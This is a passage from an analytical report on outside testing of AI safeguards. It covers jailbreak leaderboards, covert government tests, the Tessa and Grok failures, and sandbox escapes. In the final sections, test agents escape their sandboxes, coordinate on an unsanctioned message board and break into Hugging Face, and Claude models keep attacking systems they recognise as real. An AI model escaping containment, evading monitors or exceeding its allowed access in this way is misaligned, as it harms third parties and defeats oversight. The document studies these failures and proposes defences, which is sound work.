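The other 373 employers didn't necessarily break the law. The law applies only to tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. A company with no audit on its website may not use such a tool, may have decided that the law doesn't cover its tool, or may be ignoring the law. An outsider can't tell which, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

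New York State's comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025 and found it ineffective. The responsible city department relied largely on complaints, and had received two in about two years. It had also checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies.

A trial with a few dozen volunteers could have exposed much of this before the law took effect. The city could have asked each employer whether its software was covered, had an inspector answer the same question independently, and counted the disagreements. It could also have asked job applicants to find the notice and make a complaint. If the inspectors could not tell who had to publish an audit, the city could have required every large employer to state publicly whether it used such a tool, so that a missing statement would be a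 violation.

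## What outside critics find and change

Students and state auditors, not the city department in charge, discovered how poorly New York City's hiring law was working. Outsiders can also find flaws in AI safeguards. They lose nothing if a launch is late, and they may have skills the company lacks. For example, a retired insurance investigator knows how people fake a damaged parcel, which a shop's software developers may not.

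To test a safeguard, outsiders need access to the system, enough time, and some knowledge of how the safeguard works. They also need protection from being sued or banned for attacking it, and freedom to publish what they find. Four common arrangements meet these needs to very different degrees.

| Arrangement | Access and knowledge | Time | Legal protection | Freedom to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
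| Invited government testers | Prototypes, unprotected models, design details | Weeks or months | The company's permission | Usually by agreement with the company |
| Invited reviewers of a written argument | Confidential documents and answers from staff | Weeks | The company's permission | Their own opinion, without the company's secrets |
| Independent public comparison | Whatever a paying customer gets | As long as the money lasts | Uncertain | Full, though testers hold back working attacks |
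| Covert testing | An ordinary account | Until the company notices | Uncertain for private testers | Full, though testers hold back their methods |

### Government testers with special access

The UK's AI Security Institute and its US counterpart, part of NIST, have both tested safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic. The US body was called CAISI at the time. *Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) gives its current name as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

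In September 2025 OpenAI described what the US institute had found in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates websites and software for its user. The testers found two new security flaws. Other protections seemed to make both flaws useless to an attacker, until the testers combined the flaws with a prompt injection. The combined attack worked about half the time, and could have let someone control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI reported that it fixed the flaws within one business day. Finding the attack took expertise in both conventional software security and language models, and a team with only one of these might have dismissed the flaws.

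OpenAI gave the UK institute prototypes of its protections against biological misuse and a version of the model without the usual refusals. The institute sent back more than a dozen reports of weaknesses. Anthropic gave both institutes similar access to successive versions of its classifiers and let them see the classifiers' scores.

Some of the weaknesses needed only a patch, while the universal jailbreak that led Anthropic to redesign its filters took longer to fix. The company described the discovery in September 2025 and published a new design in January 2026, but those dates don't show how long its customers were exposed.

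Most of this evidence comes from OpenAI and Anthropic, which had reason to choose examples that ended in a repair. Outsiders can't tell how many reports led to no change. But the UK institute publishes some of its own research. In February 2026, its researchers described Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated method that produced universal jailbreaks against Anthropic's classifiers. The method triggers many flags while it searches for a working attack, so the researchers recommended that companies look for suspicious patterns across many requests as well as checking each exchange.

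### Reviewers who read the argument

A red team attacks the safeguard, while a reviewer checks whether the evidence supports the company's conclusion. The reviewer can find gaps that no attack on the agent would reveal. Suppose an outside accountant reads the shop's safety case and notices that all 630 honest requests came from customers who wrote in fluent English, although a fifth of the shop's customers don't.

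In October 2025 METR, a California nonprofit that tests AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's pilot report on the risk that Claude Opus 4 would sabotage work it was given. METR commented on drafts and saw material that Anthropic removed from the public version. It agreed that the risk was very low but did not accept every part of the argument.

In March 2026 METR reviewed the equivalent report on Claude Opus 4.6 and again accepted the conclusion, but it disagreed with Anthropic about how strongly the evidence supported it. Claude may have recognised some of the tests, and METR thought the tests might have missed milder misbehaviour. These criticisms would lead to more testing and better analysis, which are harder for outsiders to see than a patch.

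A METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic attacking some of the internal systems that monitor its agents. He found several new weaknesses, and Anthropic fixed some of them. METR judged that none seriously undermined the main claims in Anthropic's risk report. The exercise gave METR its own evidence, whereas someone who only reads a report depends on the company to disclose unfavorable results.

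Anthropic's policy now provides for outside review of its risk reports in some circumstances. The company still runs the process, so a reviewer who is too harsh might not be invited back. A published disagreement is some evidence that a reviewer is independent, and METR has published several.

### The price of breaking a model

Invited testers usually examine one company's product at a time, so a buyer can't tell from their results which model is better protected. FAR.AI, a nonprofit in Berkeley, ran the same attacks on four leading models. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) covered five kinds of danger: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber.

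A program assembled 1,000 attacks at random from known techniques, and an experienced red teamer chose the combinations for another 500. The researchers first tried each attack on eight harmful requests in each field. If an attack worked on at least half, they tried it on 24 new requests, and if it passed again, on the full set of 72. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the full set in any one field.

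| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

The cost of finding a jailbreak is easier to interpret than an attack success rate because it can be compared with an attacker's budget. The "novice" that Clymer and colleagues chose for their safety case has less than $30,000, which is enough to find hundreds of random jailbreaks for Grok. But the estimate assumes that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software. Timm and colleagues say that for anyone else, the estimate shows only which models are harder to break.

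FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), overstates one result when it says the $58 attack on Grok extracted harmful information in every field tested. An attack needed to succeed in only one field to count towards the $58 figure, and none of the 500 expert attacks was a universal jailbreak for biology on Grok 4.5.

Fixing the weaknesses in biology evidently did not protect the other four fields. The expert attacks on the previous version, Grok 4.3, had included ten universal jailbreaks for biology. The new version eliminated them but did about as badly as before, or worse, in the other fields.

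### How secure are the two models that held?

By the 3/*n* rule, finding nothing in 1,000 random attacks means that up to 0.3% of such attacks might still work. Timm and colleagues could have assembled more than 100 million combinations, so 0.3% would be more than 300,000 attacks. The 500 failed expert attacks are better evidence, because the same attacks worked so well against Grok and Gemini.

All 1,500 attacks were fixed in advance rather than adapted to what the model did. Nasr and colleagues found that defences that stop fixed attacks often fail against an adaptive attacker. Timm and colleagues deliberately left out adaptive methods, including Boundary Point Jailbreaking, which had already beaten an earlier version of Anthropic's defences. The $14,000 is therefore a minimum for one kind of search, and an attacker using a different method might pay less.

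The automatic judge also made mistakes. The researchers checked 600 of its decisions by hand and found that it had counted 2.3% of the failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of the real successes. In biology it missed 33%. If those misses were spread evenly, an attack that worked on every biological request would score only about 67% and would not count as universal. Some attacks on Grok 4.3 did count as universal in biology, so the misses were probably not spread evenly, but the counts are still likely to be too low.

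The judge's miss rate is hardest to estimate for the strongest models, because the hand-checked sample included only 100 answers each from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and few attacks on those models had succeeded. Timm and colleagues think the errors don't change the comparison between companies. They are probably right, given 448 universal jailbreaks for Grok and none for Claude or GPT.

The researchers did not check whether the dangerous answers were accurate, so the leaderboard doesn't measure uplift. It also covers only harmful requests, so a buyer would need other tests to compare false refusals.

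### A minimum standard, and a second scoreboard

FAR.AI published a minimum standard with the results. A model meets it if none of the listed attacks, or easily discovered combinations of them, can reliably get dangerous help from it. FAR.AI argues that every developer could meet this standard because competitors already use the necessary defences. Basing the standard on existing practice avoids much of the argument about whether the pass mark is arbitrary.

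Passing the standard would be weaker evidence than failing it, because a developer could train its model on the published attack techniques and remain vulnerable to new ones. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI held some attacks back and will revise the standard over time. The paper also suggests that governments require the standard when they buy AI systems, so that a bad result would cost a developer sales.

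FAR.AI sent the companies an unredacted report before publication so they could correct errors and improve their safeguards. The announcement doesn't quote a reply from any of them or list any fixes. FAR.AI's tests of the next versions of Grok and Gemini will make it clearer whether the criticism changed anything.

A larger comparison followed in December 2026. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* has 17 sets of tests and reports on 78 models. The company keeps its test questions private so that developers can't train on them. For chemical and biological misuse, it measures the chance that one attempt succeeds:

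| Model | Chemical | Biological |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

These rates don't contradict FAR.AI's finding that GPT-5.6 Sol held. The models differ, and a single success is much easier to achieve than a universal jailbreak. At 1.4% per attempt, someone making 50 independent attempts would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once. iAfrica, drawing on TechCrunch's reporting, says the tracker found that chemical and biological safeguards weaken under sustained pressure.

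The differences are wider for prompt injection. Testers who were given 15 attacks compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time, according to iAfrica. Anyone can download Nemotron and run it without a company's other protections, so a business that does this has to supply its own.

Gray Swan also collects attacks through public competitions in which participants don't know which model they are attacking. In one, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts, 2.8% of which broke a model. Most participants never succeeded, but the 1,179 who did averaged more than 130 successes each, so the overall rate doesn't represent either group well.

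Gray Swan has closer ties to the companies it grades than FAR.AI's description of an independent benchmark would suggest. Gray Swan (2026) advertised that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta use its services, and its co-founder Zico Kolter joined OpenAI's board in 2024. The company also developed 12 new tests with Nvidia. According to iAfrica, Gray Swan told reporters that it pays for the public tests itself and controls the findings. Nvidia's poor result suggests that cooperation doesn't guarantee a good grade. But outsiders can't inspect private test questions, so they have to rely on trust more than they would if the tester had no customers among the companies it grades.

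### Investigators posing as customers

In spring 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which carries out investigations for the US Congress, tested chatbots using a method similar to mystery shopping, in which people pretend to be customers and report how staff treated them. GAO released the results on 18 November in *Artificial Intelligence* (GAO-27-108814).

The investigators chose the four most-used platforms: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. They randomly assigned two to a bombing scenario and two to a scenario about an attack on the electrical grid. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* reports that the companies did not know about the tests. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *A Weak First Lock*, the investigators used the versions available to consumers at the time.

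GAO investigators triggered safeguards on every platform but got past all of them with common techniques. Each platform supplied information for a plan in less than 12 hours. GAO checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts. It labelled the platforms A to D, so readers can't tell which one supplied which plan, and it withheld the prompts.

Covert testing also examines what a company does after a suspicious conversation, which may differ if the company knows a tester is involved. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* reports that one company suspended an investigator's account, but only after the testing had ended. Two others removed parts of the chat histories, and the investigators couldn't tell whether this was a safety measure or a fault. FAR.AI's leaderboard measures only the model's answers, so it could not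 have shown these actions.

Claude and ChatGPT failed this test, although FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak on Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or their immediate predecessors. The results are compatible because the tests differed. FAR.AI tried fixed attacks on newer models and looked for a method that worked on most requests in a field. Each investigator had hours to adapt and, like a person planning an attack, needed only one plan.

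### What the covert test leaves open

The investigators tested each platform on one scenario, so the test shows that these failures can happen but not how often. Anthropic objected that the test had too few trials and that the platforms could not be compared. GAO agreed on both points, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing*.

It is also hard to tell how much the chatbots contributed. MeriTalk reports that the investigators combined the chatbots' answers with outside sources and their own experience to make the plans. OpenAI asked GAO to clarify where the details had come from. IBTimes UK mentions errors in the plans, including inaccurate maps, overlooked physical barriers, and a proposed date when the expected event was not taking place. An attacker using such a plan might fail, or might notice the mistakes and correct them.

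Anthropic's most important objection was that GAO had not compared the chatbots with an ordinary internet search. Without that comparison, nobody can calculate the uplift. GAO acknowledges that the information wasn't new, but says the chatbots put it together "within hours, rather than weeks or months". It did not measure how long the work would have taken without them. GAO could have tested this by giving the same task to two similar groups of investigators, one with a chatbot and one with only a search engine, and having experts mark the plans without knowing which group had written them.

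The Frontier Model Forum has drafted a scale that would make such comparisons part of rating a jailbreak. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* explains that the scale covers hacking and scores each jailbreak from zero to three on how much capability the attacker gains, how many kinds of attack it allows, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to discover. A jailbreak that offers nothing beyond existing tools gets zero for capability. The forum is taking comments until 21 December 2026 and advises against using the scale before then. A common scale would help companies decide which outside reports to deal with first, though the forum's member companies also have an interest in how serious a jailbreak appears.

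All four companies told GAO that their products had improved since the test. OpenAI gave the newer GPT-6 Astra the requests behind 325 responses and reported more refusals and safer answers, but IBTimes UK notes that nobody outside the company had verified this. Replaying old requests is also an easy test, because nobody rephrases them when the new model refuses. An unannounced repeat of GAO's test would provide much better evidence of whether the products have improved.

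Journalists and campaigners also use covert tests. SOFX's *Eight of Ten AI Chatbots Assisted Teen Users Planning Violent Attacks* (2026) reports that CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate ran hundreds of tests in which testers posed as teenagers planning violence, and that eight of ten chatbots gave practical help. A campaign group has no stake in the launch, but it may gain attention from an alarming result, so it should publish its method and its failures as fully as a company should.

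### Who may test, and who may tell

Companies select and pay many of their outside testers, decide which parts of a product to show them, and may require a non-disclosure agreement, as Anthropic does in its bounty program. A tester who hopes to be hired again has a reason to phrase criticism gently, and a company can ignore a finding that the public never sees.

Researchers who test without an invitation also risk losing their accounts or, at worst, being sued, because AI companies' terms of service commonly forbid attempts to get past safeguards. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), by Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, proposed that companies promise not to sue researchers who test in good faith and report weaknesses responsibly, and not to close their accounts for such testing. Hundreds of researchers and others signed an open letter in support.

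Companies have a fair objection to the second promise. An attacker could claim to be a researcher to avoid being banned. Longpre and colleagues suggested that independent institutions, such as universities, vet the researchers. The shop could do this on a small scale by letting a consumer organisation register a few testers, whose accounts would stay open.

A government can also leave its own findings unpublished. In October 2024 NIST helped run a red-teaming exercise at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia. Over two days, teams attacked several AI systems, including Meta's Llama, and found 139 new ways to make them misbehave. They also used NIST's guide to AI risks and found some of its categories too poorly defined to be useful. *Wired* reported in August 2025 that NIST had never published the results, and that people involved thought the agency feared a conflict with the incoming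 Trump administration.

Developers of the tested systems could still have learned from the exercise, but other companies that relied on NIST's guide could not. NIST could have released the criticism of its guide without describing any attacks. *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026), a Virginia state study, still listed a lack of "independent, verifiable safety testing" among the obstacles to understanding chatbots' risks.

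### Outsiders on the inside, and audits by law

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that AI companies admit embedded evaluators, who work inside a company but for an outside organisation. Anthropic committed to doing so, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, which GovAI published the same month, Charnock, Williams and colleagues argue that this arrangement allows deeper and more flexible assessment of risks that depend on a company's internal systems and practices.

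An embedded evaluator at the shop could watch the approvers on a bad day, read the alerts nobody answered, and ask why a manager had postponed a repair. A customer or a visiting red team would see none of this. METR's three weeks at Anthropic suggest what a short stay can uncover, but one exercise by a single researcher is weak evidence for a whole system of oversight.

The arrangement gives evaluators access but could make it harder for them to stay independent. People who share an office with a team for a year may come to see its deadlines as their own. The company also controls their access. Its pledge will mean more if the agreement lets evaluators choose what to examine, protects them from dismissal by the company, and lets them publish an unfavourable opinion after removing secrets and working attacks. If evaluators couldn't publish, the public would learn only that they were present.

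A voluntary pledge also doesn't bind companies that decline to make one. Illinois has passed a law requiring outside audits from 2028, which would give some outsiders access whether or not a company wanted critics. New York's experience with bias audits is a reason for caution. An auditor who only confirms that a company followed its own framework will add little if that framework has no measurable criteria for passing.

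Congress may add further requirements. Senator Maggie Hassan, who requested the covert test and is due to chair the Senate's homeland security committee, plans an early hearing on AI safety. She will also look into requiring more rigorous tests, according to FedScoop. Until the Illinois audits begin, outsiders will mostly have to choose between accepting deep access on a company's terms and testing freely as ordinary customers.

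## Safeguards that failed in trials or early use

Users sometimes find a failure that every planned test missed. By then, others may already have relied on the safeguard. This happened in May 2023 with a chatbot for people at risk of eating disorders.

### A chatbot that changed after its trial

The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), a US charity, offered a chatbot called Tessa, run by the company Cass. Tessa was supposed to deliver a fixed course called Body Positive. According to TheWrap's *Eating Disorder Chatbot Taken Down After Giving Weight Loss Advice*, NEDA's chief executive, Elizabeth Thompson, said the arrangement left "zero opportunity for generative programming". Tessa would choose only from replies that people had written in advance.

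Researchers had tested the course, a set of eight ten-minute conversations condensed from an online programme of cognitive behavioural therapy. Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues (2022) describe in *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* how they refined the scripts for adult women at risk. According to *Using Chatbot Technology to Improve Brazilian Adolescents’ Body Image and Mental Health*, which reviews earlier chatbots, Body Positive reduced worries about weight and body shape among at-risk American women with an average age of 21.

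The early version of Tessa already made some mistakes. *Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders* gives an example in which a user wrote that they hated their appearance and had no friends, and Tessa replied, "Keep on recognising your great qualities!" The article treats such replies as evidence that Tessa was never purely scripted, but this evidence is weak because a scripted program can also send a cheerful reply to a message it has misclassified. Researchers who find such a reply in a study can correct the script before a charity relies on it.

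In 2022 Cass changed the product. Its founder, Michiel Rauws, told NPR (2023) that a "systems upgrade" had added a generative AI question-and-answer feature, and that NEDA's contract covered it. Thompson told NPR that nobody had told NEDA about the change and that NEDA would not have approved it. Either way, the trial was no longer good evidence about the chatbot people were using.

NEDA then announced plans to replace its helpline staff with Tessa. Less than a week later it took Tessa offline, as Morris (2023) reported in *National Eating Disorder Association shuts down A.I. chatbot*. Sharon Maxwell, an advocate for people with eating disorders, had received advice from the chatbot to lose weight, count calories and measure her body fat, all of which can make an eating disorder worse. NEDA at first dismissed her account. According to Gizmodo, the psychologist Alexis Conason got similar advice,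 and outsiders can't tell how many of Tessa's 2,500 users received it.

TheWrap reports that NEDA blamed "bad actors" for tricking the chatbot. Even if some users did this, it would be a poor defence, because someone worried about their weight could ask about dieting without trying to trick the chatbot.

NEDA could have caught the change with a simple program that compared each of Tessa's replies with the approved scripts and raised an alarm if a reply was not among them. A scripted chatbot can't produce such a reply, so the first alarm would have revealed the upgrade even if Cass never mentioned it. NEDA could then have repeated the trial's conversations on the new version and added the obvious questions about losing weight. Comparing replies with scripts wouldn't work for the shop's agent, because it composes all its replies. The shop would instead have to run its fixed test set every week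 and look for changes in the outcomes.

Other researchers have kept to scripted chatbots. In *The Effectiveness of a Chatbot Single-Session Intervention for People on Waitlists*, Sharp, Dwyer and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial of a rule-based chatbot for people waiting for eating disorder treatment. Their evidence will also apply only as long as patients use the same chatbot as in the trial.

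### Conversations that outlast the safeguard

ChatGPT's safeguards could weaken during long conversations, even without an upgrade. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI told users that it trained ChatGPT to respond with "grounded honesty", and ChatGPT began suggesting breaks during long sessions. OpenAI admitted that its GPT-4o model had sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependence.

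On 26 August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* that "as the back-and-forth grows, parts of the model's safety training may degrade." ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentioned suicidal thoughts, but many messages later it might give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented.

OpenAI was sued over the suicide of a teenager who had used ChatGPT. *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is “helping people when they need it most”* reports that the lawsuit alleged ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times in their conversations, six times as often as he did. The allegation concerns one person, so it can't show how common such failures were, but OpenAI said its safeguards were weakest in this kind of conversation.

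*OpenAI to Enhance ChatGPT Safety Features* (THE Journal, 2025) reports that OpenAI considered ChatGPT's safeguards effective in short conversations. These are also the easiest to test, since a tester can send thousands of single messages in the time it takes to hold a few long conversations. When OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model in October 2025, it created new test sets to compare the update with the August version, which suggests that its older tests had not covered the problem well.

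OpenAI also promised parental controls in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) and said it would send sensitive conversations to models that reason before they answer. In *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), it said it had consulted more than 170 mental health experts for the October update and reduced unsatisfactory responses by 65% to 80%.

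The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* reports that the share of replies meeting OpenAI's standard rose from 77% to 91% for suicide and from 50% to 97% for emotional dependence. Failures fell by about 61% and 94%, respectively, but about 9% of replies in the suicide test still fell short. OpenAI also said the updated model was more than 95% reliable in longer, more difficult conversations.

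That figure is hard to interpret without knowing whether it counts whole conversations or single replies. If 95% of replies are good, a conversation with 50 replies would probably contain at least one bad one.

In 2026 OpenAI tested short safety summaries, which give the model relevant context from earlier messages. With these summaries, GPT-5.5 Instant's safe-response performance improved by 39% in cases involving suicide and self-harm and by 52% in cases involving harm to others. Readers need the starting rates to interpret these relative improvements, because a 39% rise could take a safe-response rate from 50% to about 70% or from 70% to about 97%.

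OpenAI also tested the summaries for side effects. In more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety but 4.34 for factual accuracy, so some probably contained mistakes. A false note that a user had threatened someone could distort later replies. In ordinary chats, users showed no meaningful preference between answers produced with and without the summaries. OpenAI still describes recognising risk that emerges over time as "a difficult, long-term challenge".

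OpenAI also says that GPT-6 Astra's greater resistance to jailbreaks extends to longer sequences of actions. This resistance doesn't show that the model will respond well to a person in distress, who is usually not trying to get past a guardrail.

OpenAI could have found the weakness earlier by sending the same worrying message at different points in a conversation, for example as the first, 50th and 200th message. Some conversations would contain only small talk before that message, while in others the simulated user would become gradually more distressed. If the safeguard failed only late in the small-talk conversations, length alone would be enough to weaken it. If it failed only in the distressed conversations, OpenAI would have reason to examine how the model responds to gradual changes in the user. OpenAI has since developed tests that simulate extended conversations about mental health.

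### Reporters check Grok's new limits

In late December 2025, people used xAI's chatbot Grok to alter photographs of real people to show them in revealing clothes. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* cites an analysis, reported by Bloomberg, that counted as many as 6,700 sexualised images an hour over a 24-hour period. Several governments demanded information or threatened to suspend the service.

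Musk's social network X, which includes Grok, first restricted image editing to paying users. It then promised to block all edited images of "real people in revealing clothing" worldwide, and newly generated ones where they were illegal. X is not known to have published any test of the new limits before announcing them.

Nine Reuters reporters tested them instead. In Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026), published on 3 February, they reported that Grok still produced such images even after they told it that the people shown did not consent. The security company Malwarebytes summarises the results:

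| Round | Prompts | Prompts that produced sexualised images | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 55 | 45 | 82% |
| Second, five days later | 43 | 29 | 67% |

In 31 of the 45 first-round failures, the reporters had told Grok that the person was vulnerable or that the pictures would humiliate them.

The lower rate in the second round is weak evidence of an improvement. If nothing had changed, two samples of these sizes would differ by at least this much about one time in ten. The prompts were also deliberately chosen as examples of abuse, so neither rate measures how often ordinary requests produced such images. But the samples were large enough to disprove a promise to block all such images.

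Competing systems from OpenAI, Google and Meta refused the same prompts, so it is hard to argue that refusing them was technically impossible. However, Reuters did not set out to measure how many harmless edits those systems would also refuse.

The limits seem to have worked better on Grok's public X account than in its chatbot. According to the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*, the account no longer produced the same flood of sexualised images, but the chatbot continued to make them. A company that checked only the public account could easily have concluded that it had solved the problem.

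Whatever xAI changed afterwards, researchers at the security company Mindgard again obtained sexual and violent images from Grok in July 2026, according to Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026).

X could have afforded to run a test like Reuters' before the announcement. A few employees could have volunteered photographs of themselves and tried both forbidden and harmless edits on the public account, the website and the app. Like the US government investigators who later posed as customers, they would have needed ordinary accounts to test what the public would get. If even one forbidden edit had worked, X could have delayed the announcement or promised less.

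### A reported bypass takes a model offline

Outsiders can also find a bypass whose seriousness is much less clear. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and suspended it three days later. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the US government had imposed export controls after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed the model's cybersecurity safeguards.

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a classifier it had made stricter than in any earlier release. The company had also doubled the number of people working on these safeguards. The Amazon researchers still got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

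Anthropic argues that this was routine defensive work that the classifier blocked only as a precaution. All eight other models Anthropic tested, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. This suggests that the bypass gave an attacker little extra help. However, Anthropic ran the comparison itself and published it while defending a product it wanted to return to the market.

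Anthropic trained another classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also wrongly refuses more ordinary coding requests. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. The dispute would have been easier to settle if the company and the government had agreed before launch which results would count as a serious failure.

The suspension also exposed an untested operating practice, withdrawing a model from one group of users while keeping it running for the rest. The order restricted access for foreign nationals, but Anthropic cut off everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality immediately. Willison ran a script to see when his access would end, and it recorded the last successful request shortly before 7 p.m. Pacific time on 12 June. Staff could have practised a partial withdrawal in a drill.

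### When the tests themselves are not contained

Before releasing a model, developers measure how well it can hack. They often switch off the product's usual safeguards for these tests so that refusals don't hide what the model can do. This is safe only if the test environment keeps the model away from real systems, but in 2026 agents being tested at both OpenAI and Anthropic reached them.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer meant to block open internet access and contact with the other agents. OpenAI says it had tested and validated the sandbox, but agents got out through previously unknown flaws in supporting software, which a test for known weaknesses can't rule out.

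In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research later counted about 1,200 agents that had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

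OpenAI had several chances to notice what was happening:

| Date in 2026 | Warning or event | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board and the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the board |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced it to a hacking test | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
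| 5 July | Another alert followed an outage that the agents had caused | OpenAI removed the agents' access and made repairs, then resumed testing on 7 July |
| 8 July | Agents regained internet access | OpenAI did not detect this for 11 days |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face's systems | Hugging Face disclosed an attack on 16 July, without knowing that OpenAI's agents were responsible |
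| 19 July | A monitoring tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI | OpenAI began to stop the tests and made the connection to Hugging Face the next day |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the failure as one of missed and neglected warnings. More alerts alone would not have solved it. On 27 June staff received an alert, investigated it and correctly identified the source, but let the test continue. Their findings about the message board did not reach the leaders who handled the July outage.

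OpenAI has since started building more isolated sandboxes, restricting internet access and using its own models to attack these barriers continuously. When models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in training or tests, it requires automatic monitoring of their written reasoning. It paused some training while it worked on these protections.

For the most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. If the June alert had counted as severe, this rule would have stopped the test two weeks before the attack. OpenAI can run an unannounced drill to check whether staff follow the rule.

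OpenAI had already used such monitoring elsewhere, but not on the tests involved. It says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. That estimate may be too favourable, because OpenAI improved its monitors after studying the incident. A better test would use incidents that the monitors' developers had never seen.

The choice of tasks also contributed. Of the 898 tasks in the hacking test, 198 had not been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. METR found that many of the agents involved had tasks that they could not solve as intended. Testers could have looked for such tasks beforehand and given agents an acceptable way to report that they were stuck.

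OpenAI found that agents could become more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they ran with ChatGPT's normal instructions and surrounding software. But if every test used these, OpenAI could not measure the model's full ability. Monitoring suits such tests better because it can leave the agent's behaviour unchanged until somebody needs to stop it.

METR's investigation provides independent evidence about the agents' behaviour, but not about the remedies. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and studied about 1,300 transcripts. They had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the investigators to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. METR says the permitted period began on 26 June, though almost all the transcripts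 it reviewed dated from 7 July or later.

According to Greenblatt's summary for Redwood, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the agreement also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and planned repairs. The investigation therefore did not verify OpenAI's claims about how well its monitors would have worked.

### Six runs among 141,006

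OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 test runs in which Claude might have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of these runs, Claude broke into the real systems of three organisations.

Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that provided the test environment, had left internet access open. Claude could reach the internet without exploiting a new flaw, and it treated the real systems it found as part of the exercise.

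The three models involved reacted differently:

- **Claude Opus 4.7** reached the same organisation in four runs and obtained access to several hundred rows of its production data. In each run, its reasoning eventually recognised that the system was real, but it did not stop for that reason.
- **Claude Mythos 5** published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. Its reasoning noted that this would be unacceptable on the real internet, then concluded that it was still in a simulation.
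- **An internal research model** scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the target was real.

The research model was the newest of the three, and Anthropic sees the fact that it stopped as a reason for cautious optimism, but warns that these incidents were not a controlled comparison. Even the best response came after a break-in, so developers can't rely on a model's judgement to make up for an open connection.

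The earliest incident dated from April, but Anthropic did not start its review until 23 July. It stopped all cybersecurity tests that day, identified the three incidents the next day and notified the organisations on 27 July. The two it managed to reach had not noticed anything. By contrast, Hugging Face had detected the attack on its systems before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible.

Reading a small random sample of transcripts would probably have missed all six runs. Someone who read 1,000 of the 141,006 transcripts would have had about a 4% chance of finding at least one, and would have had to read about 55,000 for a 95% chance. An automatic search for connections to unfamiliar outside addresses would have been far more practical.

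An even simpler check could have prevented the incidents. Before each test, an ordinary program in the same environment could try to contact an outside address the developer owns. If the program succeeds, the environment is not isolated and the test should not start. Anthropic acknowledges that it should have validated all internet access in advance and that live monitoring would have revealed the problem sooner.

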